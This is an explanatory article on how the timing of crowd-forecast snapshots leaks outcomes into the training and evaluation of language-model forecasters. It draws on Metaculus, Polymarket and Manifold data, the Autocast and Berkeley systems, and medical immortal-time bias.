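# Leakage of outcomes through the timing of crowd forecast snapshots

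## Crowd forecasts, their dates and their use in training

A forecasting platform is a website that asks the public for the probabilities of future events and combines the answers for each event into one number. In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, and the share price serves as a probability. Both numbers are crowd probabilities. Developers of AI forecasters, most of which are based on large language models, rely on crowd probabilities to train and test their systems.

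A crowd probability changes as news comes in, and it is often close to the right answer by the time a question nears resolution. Anyone who uses one has to choose which date's value to take, and a value from too late a date can reveal the outcome a model is supposed to forecast. Machine-learning researchers use the term leakage when information from after the time of a forecast gets into the forecast or into the training behind it.

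### How a crowd probability forms

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, asks its users for probabilities directly. A user sets a slider to, say, 70% and can revise the figure until the question closes. The site takes a median of the users' forecasts that favours recent ones. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues drew on Metaculus and four other sites to build an AI forecaster at UC Berkeley. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), they write that Metaculus numbers each person's forecasts from the earliest to the latest, gives the forecast with number *t* a weight of e^√t, and takes the weighted median, the value at which half of the total weight has accumulated.

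Suppose Ana forecasts 40%, then 50%, then 70%, then 80% over a few weeks, and Ben forecasts 30% once. Ana's four forecasts have weights of 2.7, 4.1, 5.7 and 7.4, and Ben's has a weight of 2.7. The total is 22.6, and half of that is 11.3. Adding the weights from the lowest forecast up gives 2.7 at 30%, 5.4 at 40%, 9.5 at 50% and 15.2 at 70%. The sum first passes 11.3 at 70%, so the crowd probability is 70%. An ordinary median of the same five forecasts would be 50%.

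The worked example in Metaculus's FAQ doesn't fit this description well, because it counts only one standing forecast per person. Alex holds 80% for five days, Bailey holds 60% and withdraws after the third day, and Cedar joins on the second day with 20%. The crowd probability runs 70%, 60%, 60%, 50%, 50%. The rule may have changed, or the Berkeley summary may be loose. Either way, the crowd probability follows recent opinion with some lag, since a forecast stands until its owner changes or withdraws it. By default, Metaculus now withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's life, but that is still five weeks on a year-long question. Bailey's withdrawal doesn't change the figure for day two. The question's crowd history is the dated series of these crowd probabilities.

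On Polymarket, the forecast comes from an order book, a list of open offers to buy and sell shares priced between $0 and $1. The site displays the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. If those are $0.34 and $0.40, it displays $0.37, or 37%. If the gap between them exceeds ten cents, the site instead shows the price of the last trade, which may be old in a quiet market.

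Manifold runs on play money. It matches a bet against other users' open offers first and sends the rest to an automated market maker, a program that is always available to trade and raises the price of whatever people buy. Manifold's *Maniswap* adapts this program from Uniswap, an exchange for crypto tokens. In the simplest version, the program holds a pool of Yes and No shares and keeps the product of the two quantities constant. If the pool starts with 100 of each, the price of Yes is 50%. A trader who spends 50 on Yes adds 50 shares of each kind to the pool and then takes out Yes shares until the product is back at 10,000. That leaves 150 No and about 67 Yes, so the new price is 150/217, or 69%. One person's bet has moved the "crowd" forecast by 19 points, which matters when the data come from a thinly traded market.

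### The dates in a question's life

Halawi and colleagues print one Metaculus question in full, about SpaceX's large rocket: "Will Starship achieve liftoff before Monday, May 1st, 2023?" This is a deadline question, of the form "Will X happen by date D?" Such a question can resolve early only as Yes, because the event could still happen at any time before the deadline.

| Date in 2023 | Name of the date | The Starship question |
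|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Opening | Metaculus publishes the question |
| 20 April | Event date | Starship leaves the launchpad |
| 20 April | News date | The public learns of the liftoff |
| 20 April | Resolution date | Metaculus declares the answer, Yes |
| 30 April | Scheduled close | Last day for forecasts, as announced at the opening |

The crowd forecast starts at 0.725 on 17 April, reaches 0.793 the same day, drops below 0.67 on the 18th and ends at 0.734 on the 20th. The printed entries have dates but no hours, so we can only infer from its value that the last one came before liftoff. Forecasters who had watched the rocket rise would have had no reason to stay near 73%.

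When a launch is broadcast live, three of the dates fall on the same day, but usually they are further apart. If unemployment falls below 4% in January, the event happens in January, but the public learns of it only when the statistics come out. The platform may then take longer still to resolve the question. Another question in the Berkeley data asked whether Bongbong Marcos would win the 2022 Philippine presidential election. It stopped taking forecasts on 8 May, the day before the vote, but its resolution date is 26 May, long after the count had made the winner clear.

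Trading can continue after news reveals the outcome but before the market resolves. On Manifold, the person who created a market also resolves it and can extend its closing date. In an older help page, Manifold encourages creators to leave ordinary markets open for as long as possible, because each bet's payout is fixed when the user places it, so people who bet after the news do not harm earlier bettors. As a result, a crowd history can continue for days after the answer is public, with the price near 0 or 1.

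The scheduled close is also less reliable than it looks. On average, questions in the Berkeley corpus had a window of about 70 days but resolved after 42. When events settle a question early, Metaculus lets a moderator move the effective close to a time when the answer was still uncertain. The site is stricter about retroactive closure, where the new closing time depends on when the event took place, and permits it only if that timing has no bearing on the outcome. A question about whether a launch succeeds may close retroactively because success depends little on the date, but a question about a snap election may not, because the party in power tends to pick a date that suits it. The Starship question asks about timing itself, so it may not close retroactively either.

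A close date downloaded years later may therefore have been revised. Halawi and colleagues list a question on whether Donald Trump would issue another collection of NFTs (digital collectibles) before the 2024 presidential election. Its close and resolution dates are both 12 December 2023, almost eleven months before the deadline. Someone appears to have overwritten the scheduled close date once the answer was known.

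The researcher chooses two more dates. The forecast date is the date from which the model has to forecast, and the model may read nothing from after it. A snapshot is a single crowd probability that the researcher takes from the crowd history, and the snapshot date is when that probability was current. If the two dates coincide, the snapshot is a matched-time price. For a model that forecasts the Starship question from 19 April, the matched-time price is around 0.70.

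### The Brier score

To compare a model with a crowd, or one crowd with another, researchers mostly use the Brier score. For a single forecast it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for Yes and 0 for No; for many forecasts it is the mean of these squares. Lower is better. The last crowd probability on the Starship question would have scored

- if Starship lifted off in time: (0.734 − 1)² = 0.071
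- if it did not: (0.734 − 0)² = 0.539

Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. For comparison, Metaculus reports 0.108 for its crowd on questions that resolved in 2021.

The score rewards honest forecasts because its expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the event's true probability. If an event has true probability *p* and someone forecasts *f*, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero only when f = p, and the second does not depend on the forecast. Even a perfect forecaster therefore has an expected score above zero when the outcome is uncertain. For events with a 70% chance, the best attainable average is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

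### Why anyone trains on a crowd

The obvious way to teach a model to forecast is to show it questions with their outcomes, but open questions can take a long time to resolve. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that testing a forecaster on open questions can take months or years. Training on the outcomes of those questions involves the same delay. One question in the Berkeley data, on whether the US health authorities would put a coronavirus variant in their gravest class, opened in July 2021 and resolved in August 2022. Another asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. If the country had stayed at peace, that question would have taken more than a decade to resolve No. A crowd probability, by contrast, is available soon after a question opens.

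Outcomes are also noisy training labels. If an event has a 70% chance given everything public on the forecast date, the outcome will be 1 seven times in ten and 0 otherwise, so its mean squared distance from the true probability is 0.21. A crowd forecast of 60% has a squared distance of 0.01. Estimating the 70% from outcomes alone, with a standard error of five points, takes about 84 questions of the same kind (0.21 divided by 0.05²). A crowd forecast within five points of the true probability is as accurate with a single question. The outcome also gives every forecast date the same label, whereas a crowd history gives a different one for each.

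A crowd probability used as a training target in place of the outcome is a proxy label. Adding more questions averages out the noise in outcomes, but if the crowd's errors lean one way, it doesn't remove that bias from the labels. Halawi and colleagues found, somewhat reassuringly, that the crowd in their data was well calibrated, meaning that events to which it gave 70% happened about 70% of the time. But in the same test set the crowd scored 0.104 on Metaculus questions and 0.200 on Manifold questions (lower is better), although Manifold's questions may have been harder.

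### Label, input, yardstick

A crowd snapshot can serve as a training label, an input to a forecast or a benchmark, and the Berkeley project used it in all three ways. Halawi and colleagues averaged the model's own forecast with the crowd's and trained on the result. They also mixed the crowd's forecasts into the system's finished ones, with four parts crowd to one part model. The mixture scored 0.146, compared with the benchmark of 0.149 for the crowd alone and 0.179 for the system alone. Crowd forecasts can also become an input unintentionally. Paleka and colleagues warn that forecasts from these sites may be in a model's training data or appear in its search results, in which case a model that "matches the crowd" may only have copied it.

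This leakage would not occur if researchers worked in real time, because later crowd probabilities would not exist yet. Working in real time is usually impractical, so researchers backtest. They take questions that have already resolved, set a forecast date in the past and withhold everything the model could not have known then. The whole crowd history is already on file, so late entries are as easy to fetch as early ones. If the snapshot date falls after the forecast date, the crowd may have reacted to news that the model was not allowed to read. If it falls after the news date, the snapshot is nearly the outcome itself. Even without the crowd probability, the rule for picking the snapshot date can leak information. A rule that counts back from the resolution date depends on when the question ended, and a deadline question that ended early must have resolved Yes.

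## What a late snapshot teaches a model

A snapshot taken too late can enter a training set in three ways. It can be the label the model is trained to match, it can be part of the model's input, or its date can depend on how the question resolved. Late labels are often harmless, but late inputs and outcome-dependent dates usually do harm. The numerical examples in this section are invented and use round numbers and an idealized crowd.

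### A late label with an early input

Suppose a model forecasts a question as of 1 March, using articles published up to that day. The crowd probability on 1 March is 0.60, but the developer mistakenly uses the crowd probability from 1 April as the label. An important report has come out in between, and the crowd probability is now either 0.95 or 0.05.

If the crowd is calibrated, the late labels still teach the model the 1 March forecast of 60%, although they look like leakage because they reflect a report the model hasn't read. Calibration requires the chance *q* of the upward move to satisfy 0.95q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.60, so q = 0.611. If q were higher, 60% would have been too low a forecast on 1 March. Over many such questions, the label is 0.95 about 61% of the time and 0.05 about 39% of the time, and nothing in the model's articles separates the two groups. If training minimises the squared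 error, the model does best by answering with the average label, 0.60.

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Its expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its current value. Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, explain why ideal forecasts of a fixed event form a martingale. Each forecast is the expected value of the same outcome *Y* (1 or 0), given the information F_t available at time *t*, so p_t = E(Y | F_t). Later forecasts use more information, but their average over everything that information might turn out to be is still p_t.

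The late label does add noise. Foster and Stine show that the squared changes in an ideal forecast, from a starting value *p* to the resolution, have an expected sum of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for a forecast of 0.60. The move between March and April contributes 0.611 × 0.35² + 0.389 × 0.55² = 0.19, and the remaining 0.05 is the uncertainty left in April. So the April label has a variance of 0.19 around the right answer, compared with 0.24 for the outcome and zero for the matched-time price. A developer would need about a fifth fewer questions with April labels than with outcomes for the same precision.

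The outcome is the latest possible label for training a forecasting model. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes training the language model Qwen3-32B on outcomes. The model makes four forecasts of each event from information available at an earlier time, and after the event resolves, each forecast earns a reward based on its logarithmic score. Hardly anyone would call that leakage, and training on a crowd probability from a week before resolution is a milder version of the same practice.

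*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) provides a real example of a late label. The model forecasts how announced takeovers will end, and its training target for a bad ending blends the actual outcome with a market-implied probability from seven days after the forecast date. The market's share of the blend appears to be 30% when the deal is announced, and it falls to zero as the deal nears its end. The same 70/30 blend in the March example would still average 0.60, with a variance of 0.22, so the seven-day shift is not a flaw in itself. The split of the remaining probability between two kinds of good ending is harder to defend on these grounds, because GPT-5 makes it with access to material written after the deal ended, and a split made in hindsight is not guaranteed to average out to the right one.

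### What the martingale argument assumes

The crowd's errors are harmless to a model trained on its probabilities only if they are unrelated to anything the model reads, including the topic. Calibration in the usual sense doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the crowd gives 60% to a thousand questions, half on politics and half on sport, and 50% of the political events and 70% of the sporting events happen. The crowd is calibrated overall, but the model learns to predict 60% for both topics.

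A later label can help here. As the crowd learns how events are turning out, the average political label moves towards 50% and the average sporting label towards 70%, so the labels become noisier but less biased. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an earlier market price, a later one and the outcome as candidate labels. It notes that a model trained only on market predictions will have trouble surpassing the market. It also warns that, with outcomes as labels, a model that learns to put 100% on uncertain events may not be learning to search and reason well.

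Researchers can partly check a crowd history for this. Foster and Stine recommend regressing changes in the forecast on earlier forecasts, which should give coefficients of zero, and comparing the total squared movement with p(1 − p). More movement than that means the forecasts swing too much. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) describes a version of the second test that compares the movement in any period with the fall in uncertainty over the same period and sorts the results by time to resolution. This version is useful for choosing a snapshot date because a crowd may update well in the last week and badly in the months before.

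A failed test can have several causes, though. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies similar tests to the beliefs of AI agents and describes a case in which the tests would wrongly flag a rational agent for over-reacting. In a thin market, one stray bet that other traders quickly reverse also looks like over-reaction.

Stale prices are a separate problem for the argument. Suppose news on 1 March raises the true chance from 60% to 95%, but the last trade was on 27 February. A model trained on that news with the label 0.60 learns that such news doesn't matter. The traders who set the price must have seen everything in the model's articles, so recording the price on 1 April doesn't help if nobody has traded since February.

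What the model learns also depends on the loss function. Squared error and the usual logarithmic loss are smallest when the model predicts the average label, while absolute error is smallest when it predicts the median. Since 61% of the April labels are 0.95, a model trained with absolute error would learn to answer 0.95.

The model must also not have learned the outcome during its original training. If it did, a late label rewards it for recalling the result, because the result predicts whether the label is 0.95 or 0.05. Recall doesn't help it predict a matched-time label of 0.60. Developers often rely on a model's stated knowledge cutoff to rule out such recall, but Paleka and colleagues give an example in which that may not have worked. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 denied knowledge of a Biden–Xi meeting that year. When they told it that its cutoff was November,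 it gave the correct date, 15 November. They couldn't confirm a leak, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible November meeting and the model may have guessed the date.

Training itself can create such memories. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model trained on who won an election has learned something about who won the primaries. The martingale property holds on average over all the ways the world might have gone, but a training set contains only one of them. If 200 questions depend on the same election, their late labels are all shifted toward that election's result, and adding more of these questions doesn't average out the shift. The model will then look good on other questions from the same period, for reasons that won't carry over to the next period. Matched-time prices have much less of this problem, because the crowd didn't know who would win on the forecast date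 either.

### A late input

Now suppose the labels are the outcomes, but the developer puts the crowd probability from 1 April into a prompt that asks for a forecast as of 1 March. If the April crowd is calibrated, the model does best by repeating that probability. Its expected Brier score is then 0.05, although the best possible score from March information is 0.24. The model's output is an April forecast labeled as a March one, and training does little to teach the model to use the articles.

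The problem is worse if the input comes from after the news date. Suppose the results are public by 1 April but trading is slow, so the price is 0.95 on every question whose answer was Yes and 0.05 on every other. The model learns to round, treating anything above one half as a certain Yes. In real use, it is given a live crowd probability of 0.60 and outputs a forecast close to 1. That forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.40, whereas repeating the 0.60 would have scored 0.24.

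Labels and inputs differ because a model never sees the label when it forecasts. It has to predict the label from its inputs, and if those are early enough, later news only adds noise to the label. But the model can copy a late input directly. The developer could fix the April example by moving the forecast date to 1 April, since an April forecast may use April's crowd forecast.

Late articles cause the same problem as late crowd probabilities. A model trained on them learns to rely on sentences that report the result, which don't exist in real use. Restricting a search engine by date doesn't reliably keep late articles out. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January–September of that year. One result was dated 14 January but mentioned the prize, which the committee announced in October. Later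 events can also influence which correctly dated results appear prominently, because today's search engine ranks them. When they searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, American politics featured prominently, although the date only became associated with it in 2021.

*Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for training and testing forecasting agents, flags any article published later than two days before the market's recorded close, as well as earlier articles that already state the result. The date check alone is not enough for deadline questions, because the event can happen well before the deadline. If the event happens on day 40 but the recorded close is still the scheduled day 100, an article from day 41 passes the date check by almost two months, and only the content check can catch it.

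Another approach is to examine the finished forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) includes a prompt for reviewing very confident forecasts that turned out to be correct. The reviewing model checks for explicit statements of the outcome, past-tense language about events after the cutoff, and information that only became available later. This should catch a model that describes the result in its reasoning. A late article that moves a forecast from 60% to 75% would probably go undetected, because that forecast isn't confident enough to be reviewed.

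### Snapshot dates that depend on the outcome

In the next example, every crowd probability is correct, and only the rule for choosing the snapshot date is flawed. A deadline question opens on day 0, and its deadline and scheduled close are both on day 100. Until the event happens, it has the same chance of happening each day (a constant hazard), set so that half of all such questions resolve Yes. An open question with *r* days left therefore has a 1 − 2^(−r/100) chance of resolving Yes. Assume that the crowd always gives exactly this probability and that the platform resolves the question as soon as the event happens.

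| Rule for the snapshot date | Date if the answer is No | Date if the answer is Yes | Share of Yes in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days before resolution | Day 93 | Any day before day 93 | 48% |
| Halfway through the realised life | Day 50 | Any day before day 50 | 50% |
| 7 days before the scheduled close, if still open | Day 93 | Day 93 | 4.7% |
| 30 days after opening, if still open | Day 30 | Day 30 | 38% |

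If a question's event happens on day 40, a snapshot taken seven days before resolution falls on day 33, when the crowd probability is 37%. That was a good forecast, since 67 days remained before the deadline. But every question that resolves No runs to the deadline on day 100, so its snapshot falls exactly seven days before the deadline. A model that knows the forecast date and reads the deadline in the question can therefore infer that the answer is No if the two are seven days apart and Yes if they are further apart. Such a model scores 0 on this sample and the crowd scores 0.23, so the model appears to have beaten a crowd that made the best possible forecasts. Halawi and colleagues warned about choosing forecast dates by counting back from resolution.

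Taking the snapshot halfway through a question's realised life is no safer, because the question that ended on day 40 gets a snapshot on day 20, while every question that resolved No gets one on day 50. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) presents a benchmark of 120 resolved markets, with snapshots after the first 20% and the first 50% of trading and 24 hours before settlement. How much those dates reveal depends on the markets. An election market ends at about the same time whoever wins, so its lifespan reveals little about the answer, but a market on whether a minister will resign by June ends early only if the minister resigns.

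The two rules in the bottom half of the table use dates that were fixed when the question opened. They produce very different shares of Yes, but a model can usefully learn both because each is the true chance of a Yes if the question is still open on that date. That chance is 38% on day 30 and 4.7% on day 93.

The harm from a bad rule also depends on the label. If the forecast date is day 33 and the label is that day's crowd probability, the model learns 37%, which is correct. Bad dates cause harm when the label is the outcome or a later crowd probability, or when the developer scores forecasts against outcomes. With real crowds, using the same day's crowd probability as the label prevents only part of the harm, because questions heading for a Yes tend to have higher crowd probabilities than the model's articles would suggest.

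#### The same error in medicine

Medical researchers know several versions of this problem. Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, built models to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. When they set the time of prediction 24 hours before death or discharge, for both training and testing, the model reached an AUROC of 0.963. (The AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random one who survived, so 0.5 is guessing.) But patients about to die look sicker than patients about to go home, and no doctor knows when a stay has exactly 24 hours left. The model did much worse on test cases timed from admission. Among models that made repeated predictions on realistic test data, the one trained on examples counted back from the end of the stay reached 0.831, compared with 0.882 for the one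 trained on examples counted forward from admission.

They mention a sepsis risk model that used length of stay as an input, which they take as a clear sign that its developers selected examples by looking backwards. The number of days left to the deadline can play the same role in a forecasting model.

Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal bias in case-control design*, used childbirth as an extreme case. They trained models on insurance records of 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December 2015 and 30,000 who did not give birth that year. Each model used one month of records from three months before the birth, or before a matched date for the other women. The models did well on test data built in the same way, but much worse when the researchers used them to predict births from everyone's January records. Most women who would give birth in late autumn had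 only just conceived by January or weren't pregnant yet, and the models predicted with high confidence that they would not give birth. Using a better algorithm didn't fix the problem, since a neural network beat a simpler model on the matched test data but did worse than it on the January records.

A related error in studies of treatments is called immortal time bias. Immortal time is a stretch of follow-up during which the study's design makes death, or whatever outcome is under study, impossible. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* (Yang, Burgess and Schooling, 2025) uses the example of whether winning a Nobel Prize prolongs life. If researchers count survival from the publication of the discovery, the winners must have lived until their award, while the scientists in the comparison group could have died at any time. When a snapshot is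 dated by counting back seven days from resolution, those seven days are immortal in the same sense, because no question in the sample could have resolved during them.

The effect can be large enough to reverse a finding. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. A design with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, which made the treatment look strongly protective. Aligning the starting dates as a randomised trial would raised the ratio to 1.12 and removed the apparent benefit.

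One remedy, the landmark approach, corresponds to the "if still open" rules in the table. Researchers pick a fixed date, drop everyone who died before it and classify the rest by the treatment they had received by then. Yang and colleagues caution that dropping the early deaths can bias the estimated treatment effect. Forecasters don't have this problem, because a forecast on day 30 is only about questions still open that day.

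*The hazard of using the Poisson model* mentions a time-matched alternative, which pairs each treated patient with someone not yet treated on the same date. A forecasting dataset could likewise pair each Yes question with a No question, using snapshots taken the same number of days after opening. A model then couldn't use the snapshot's day to predict the outcome, but half of the sample would be Yes by construction, so the model's probabilities would need correcting before use. *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* repeats a checklist for immortal time, and one item is whether the starting date differs between the groups. The equivalent check for a forecasting dataset is to plot the days left to the deadline separately for Yes and No questions.

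#### Repeated snapshots and missing questions

Many datasets contain several snapshots of each question and need a way to weight them. With one snapshot for every day that a question is open, only 31% of the snapshots in the example belong to Yes questions, because the No questions stay open longer. This lower share does not mislead a model, because on any given day the share of Yes among the open questions is the chance that a question still open that day will resolve Yes.

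Drawing the same number of snapshots from each deadline question brings back some of the leak. Sherman and colleagues sampled their patients this way, drawing six examples from each stay so that long stays wouldn't dominate the training data, and their AUROC rose from 0.882 to 0.900. A deadline question that closes early, however, must have resolved Yes. If a developer draws one random open day from each question, a question that lasted 20 days is five times as likely as one that lasted 100 to contribute a snapshot from day 10. As a result, 71% of the snapshots from day 10 belong to Yes questions, while a question still open on that day has a 46% chance of resolving Yes. Weighting each question by its scheduled length avoids this, because that length was known when the question opened.

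Questions can also drop out of the data because of how they resolved. Suppose the forecast date is the opening, when the crowd probability is 0.50, and the label is the crowd probability 30 days later. By then 19% of the questions have resolved Yes and no longer have a live price. If the developer drops them, the average label is 0.38, and the model learns to forecast 12 points too low. If the developer labels them 1, the average is 0.19 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.38, or about 0.50. The martingale argument holds only if the questions that resolved early stay in the data.

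The download date can have a similar effect. If someone collects all resolved questions on day 60, every question of this kind in the collection resolved Yes, because the others are still open. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows its test was compiled in 2025 can deduce that the answer is No, because a Yes could not have been confirmed before 2026, when she would have turned 100. They found that at least 3.8% of the Berkeley dataset and at least 10% of another dataset allowed this kind of deduction. They recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the evaluation date. For deadline questions, this means waiting until the deadline even when the answer is known earlier.

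### Correcting the crowd

Some developers want a model that improves on the crowd's forecast rather than one that replaces it. The simplest way is a weighted average, with weight *w* on the model and 1 − w on the crowd. Let *A* be the model's mean squared error, *B* the crowd's, and *C* the average product of their two errors, which measures how far they are wrong in the same direction on the same questions (loosely, their covariance). The average forecast then has a mean squared error of

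w²A + (1 − w)²B + 2w(1 − w)C

and setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

w = (B − C) / (A + B − 2C)

Suppose the developer estimates this weight with an early snapshot, and the model and the crowd are equally good. Let A = B = 0.20 and C = 0.16, so their errors mostly overlap but not completely. The best weight is 0.04/0.08, or one half, and the combined forecast scores 0.18, better than either alone.

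With a late snapshot, the model gets no weight. If the crowd is calibrated in the strict sense and has all the model's information, its remaining error is unrelated to any forecast the model could make. The model's error is the crowd's error plus the gap between their forecasts. That gap is unrelated to the crowd's error, so C equals B and the numerator of the formula is zero. In the March example, the model forecasts 0.60 and has a squared error of 0.24, while the April crowd has a squared error of 0.05. Equal weights would give 0.10, twice the error of the crowd alone.

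This test shows that the model adds nothing to the crowd's April forecast, but a developer who ran it would conclude that the model adds nothing to the crowd in general. The test provides very little evidence about whether the model could have improved the crowd's forecast on 1 March, when someone might have used it. Mismatched dates can also make the model seem more useful than it is. If the model reads articles up to April and the crowd probability dates from March, the formula may put all the weight on the model because it has had an extra month of news.

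The formula also gives rough estimates for the Berkeley results, where Halawi and colleagues gave their system a weight of one fifth. That weight and the overall scores of the system, the crowd and the mixture imply that C was about 0.136. The best weight would then have been about 0.23, close to the one they used. On questions where the crowd was between 30% and 70%, the system scored 0.238, the crowd 0.240 and the mixture 0.233. If the mixture used the same weights there, the best weight on the system would have been about one half. These estimates are crude, because the gaps between the scores are about the size of their standard errors. Still, a model has more to add while the crowd is undecided, and late snapshots contain fewer such cases.

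Paleka and colleagues propose that ambitious benchmarks measure how much better a system forecasts than the crowd, and argue that the system could then be given past market prices openly. This test works only if the crowd probability comes from the date of the model's forecast. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) notes that a market's final price includes information that arrived right up to resolution.

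## Autocast and the Berkeley forecasting system

Two projects based at UC Berkeley, from 2022 and 2024, were among the first to train language models on dated crowd forecasts. Newer models have since outperformed both systems, but developers still face the same choices about dates.

### Autocast

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) introduced Autocast, a dataset of 6,707 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell. Each question comes with its history of crowd forecasts. The dataset also includes more than 200 gigabytes of news articles from 2016 to mid-2022, sorted by publication date so that researchers can limit a model to news published by a given date. The test questions resolved between mid-2021 and mid-2022, and the training questions come from before that.

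The Autocast paper describes two main types of model. FiD Static reads the ten most relevant articles from the whole period a question was open and is trained to predict the outcome. FiD Temporal reads one article for each day and makes a new forecast every day. Its training target is the average of that day's crowd probability and the outcome. When the crowd is at 60%, the target is 80% if the answer turns out to be Yes and 30% if it is No.

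Although this target contains the outcome, a model trained on it doesn't learn hindsight. If the crowd is calibrated, the two values average 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.60, the right forecast for that day. The variance around that forecast is 0.06, a quarter of the variance of the outcome alone. The crowd's half of the target is a matched-time price, so it adds no noise from later news.

Zou and colleagues also suggest training on questions that haven't resolved yet, with the crowd forecast as a proxy label. Almost half of Autocast's questions were still open. Including them enlarges the sample and restores the open deadline questions that a training set of resolved questions leaves out. The crowd histories should then stop at the training cutoff, because a crowd forecast from 2022 reflects events from the test period.

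The daily crowd forecasts made little difference to the headline results. On a combined score for all question types, FiD Temporal averaged 37.8 and FiD Static 37.2 (higher is better), and the largest FiD Static model had the best single result. Zou and colleagues conclude that the crowd forecasts neither helped nor harmed. But for true/false questions this score depends only on whether a forecast is on the right side of 50%, and the averaged target is always on the same side as the outcome. A benefit from the crowd would be more likely to appear in the probabilities themselves. The calibration error (the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies) was 40% for the largest FiD Static model, 17% for FiD Temporal and 8% for the crowd. Zou and colleagues credit the crowd forecasts with the improvement, but FiD Temporal also has a different design and is given different articles,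 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the crowd forecasts.

#### When the crowd was right 92% of the time

The best Autocast model answered 65.4% of true/false questions correctly, compared with 92.4% for the crowd (Halawi and colleagues give the crowd's figure as 92.8%). The crowd's figure is based on its last forecast before each question closed, so it measures how often the crowd was on the right side of 50% at the end, when it knew the most. Zou and colleagues found that, on questions open for at least two months, the crowd's accuracy rose steadily up to the resolution date.

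The comparison with the models is fair in one respect, since they could read news up to the close or the resolution, whichever applied. But neither date is when the outcome was first reported. An article that gives the answer can appear before the platform resolves the question, and Autocast's rule allows the models to read it.

One question in *AutoCast++* (Yan, Seraj and colleagues, 2023) asked how many hurricanes of category 4 or above would occur in the Atlantic between 5 July and 30 November 2019. The cited system found an article from 29 November that looked back on the season, named two category 5 hurricanes and reported that forecasters expected no more storms. The correct answer was two. An older search method had found articles from near the start of the question, which, according to the paper, "lack depth for a retrospective answer". A model that answers from the November article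 is reading a summary of what happened, although nothing in its input is dated after the question closed.

Their search method is designed to favour such articles. Yan and colleagues measured how fast the crowd's probability for the correct answer rose at each stage of a question's life and averaged this over the dataset. They then gave more weight to articles from the stages with the fastest rise, which were mostly near the end. The weights depend on known answers, but a single curve averaged over all questions reveals very little about any one of them. The greater risk comes from the dates in the model's input, which include the question's start and end dates and each article's publication date. If the end date is the scheduled close and the articles stop at an early resolution, the model can infer from the gap that the question ended early.

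Yan and colleagues also used the daily crowd forecasts to add a second training objective, estimating how much probability the crowd gave to the correct answer on each date. The objective raised true/false accuracy from 62.0% to 62.5% in a basic model, but the full model scored 66.7% with or without it. Their largest model reached 67.9%. Halawi and colleagues report that a competition with a large prize pool didn't produce a system close to the human forecasters either.

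### Comparing 92% with 77%

In the Berkeley system's test set, the crowd was on the right side of 50% only 77.0% of the time. Halawi and colleagues take this as a sign that their questions are harder than Autocast's, and note that their system still got 71.5% right. But their crowd figure averages over up to five dates per question, most of them early in the question's life, while Autocast's uses the last forecast. The lower crowd accuracy could therefore reflect earlier forecasts rather than harder questions.

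The platforms also differ. Almost two-thirds of the Berkeley test questions come from Polymarket and Manifold, which Autocast doesn't include. The crowd's accuracy was 86.6% on Metaculus, 79.9% on Polymarket and 67.9% on Manifold. On the platforms that also supplied Autocast, the crowd's average accuracy, weighted by number of questions, was about 84.5%, so the change of platforms may account for about half of the 15-point gap.

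The published results also allow a rough estimate of the dates' effect. The crowd's accuracy was 74.4% on the first three dates. If those dates supply about two-thirds of the forecasts, as Halawi and colleagues state in their text, accuracy on the last two dates must have been around 82%, five points above the overall average. Platform and date together would then explain most of the gap. But the two effects may overlap, and the datasets also differ in their years and in how the researchers selected questions.

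Following the same questions over time is a better way to measure the effect of time than comparing 92% with 77%, because it holds the questions constant. Halawi and colleagues list crowd forecasts for ten sample questions after 25%, 50% and 90% of the time from opening to resolution. Between the 25% and 90% points, the crowd's mean Brier score falls from 0.188 to 0.150, and the number of forecasts on the right side of 50% rises from eight to nine. Ten hand-picked questions can't establish the size of the effect.

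### Five dates for each question

Halawi and colleagues wanted to test their system at several stages of each question's life. They call the forecast date the retrieval date, because the system may retrieve articles only up to that day. They set the dates with the formula

date_k = opening + (scheduled close − opening − 1)^(k/5), for k = 1 to 5,

with all times in days. The gaps grow geometrically. They give two reasons for this choice: questions tend to be most active soon after they open, and many scheduled closes are much later than the actual resolution.

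The Starship question opened on 17 April 2023 and was scheduled to close 13 days later, on 30 April. Subtracting one gives 12, so the offsets are 12 to the power of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

| k | Days after opening | Date | Status | Crowd probability that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 18 April | Open | 0.65 to 0.74 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 19 April | Open | 0.69 to 0.72 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 21 April | Resolved on 20 April | None |
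| 4 | 7.3 | 24 April | Resolved | None |
| 5 | 12 | 29 April | Resolved | None |

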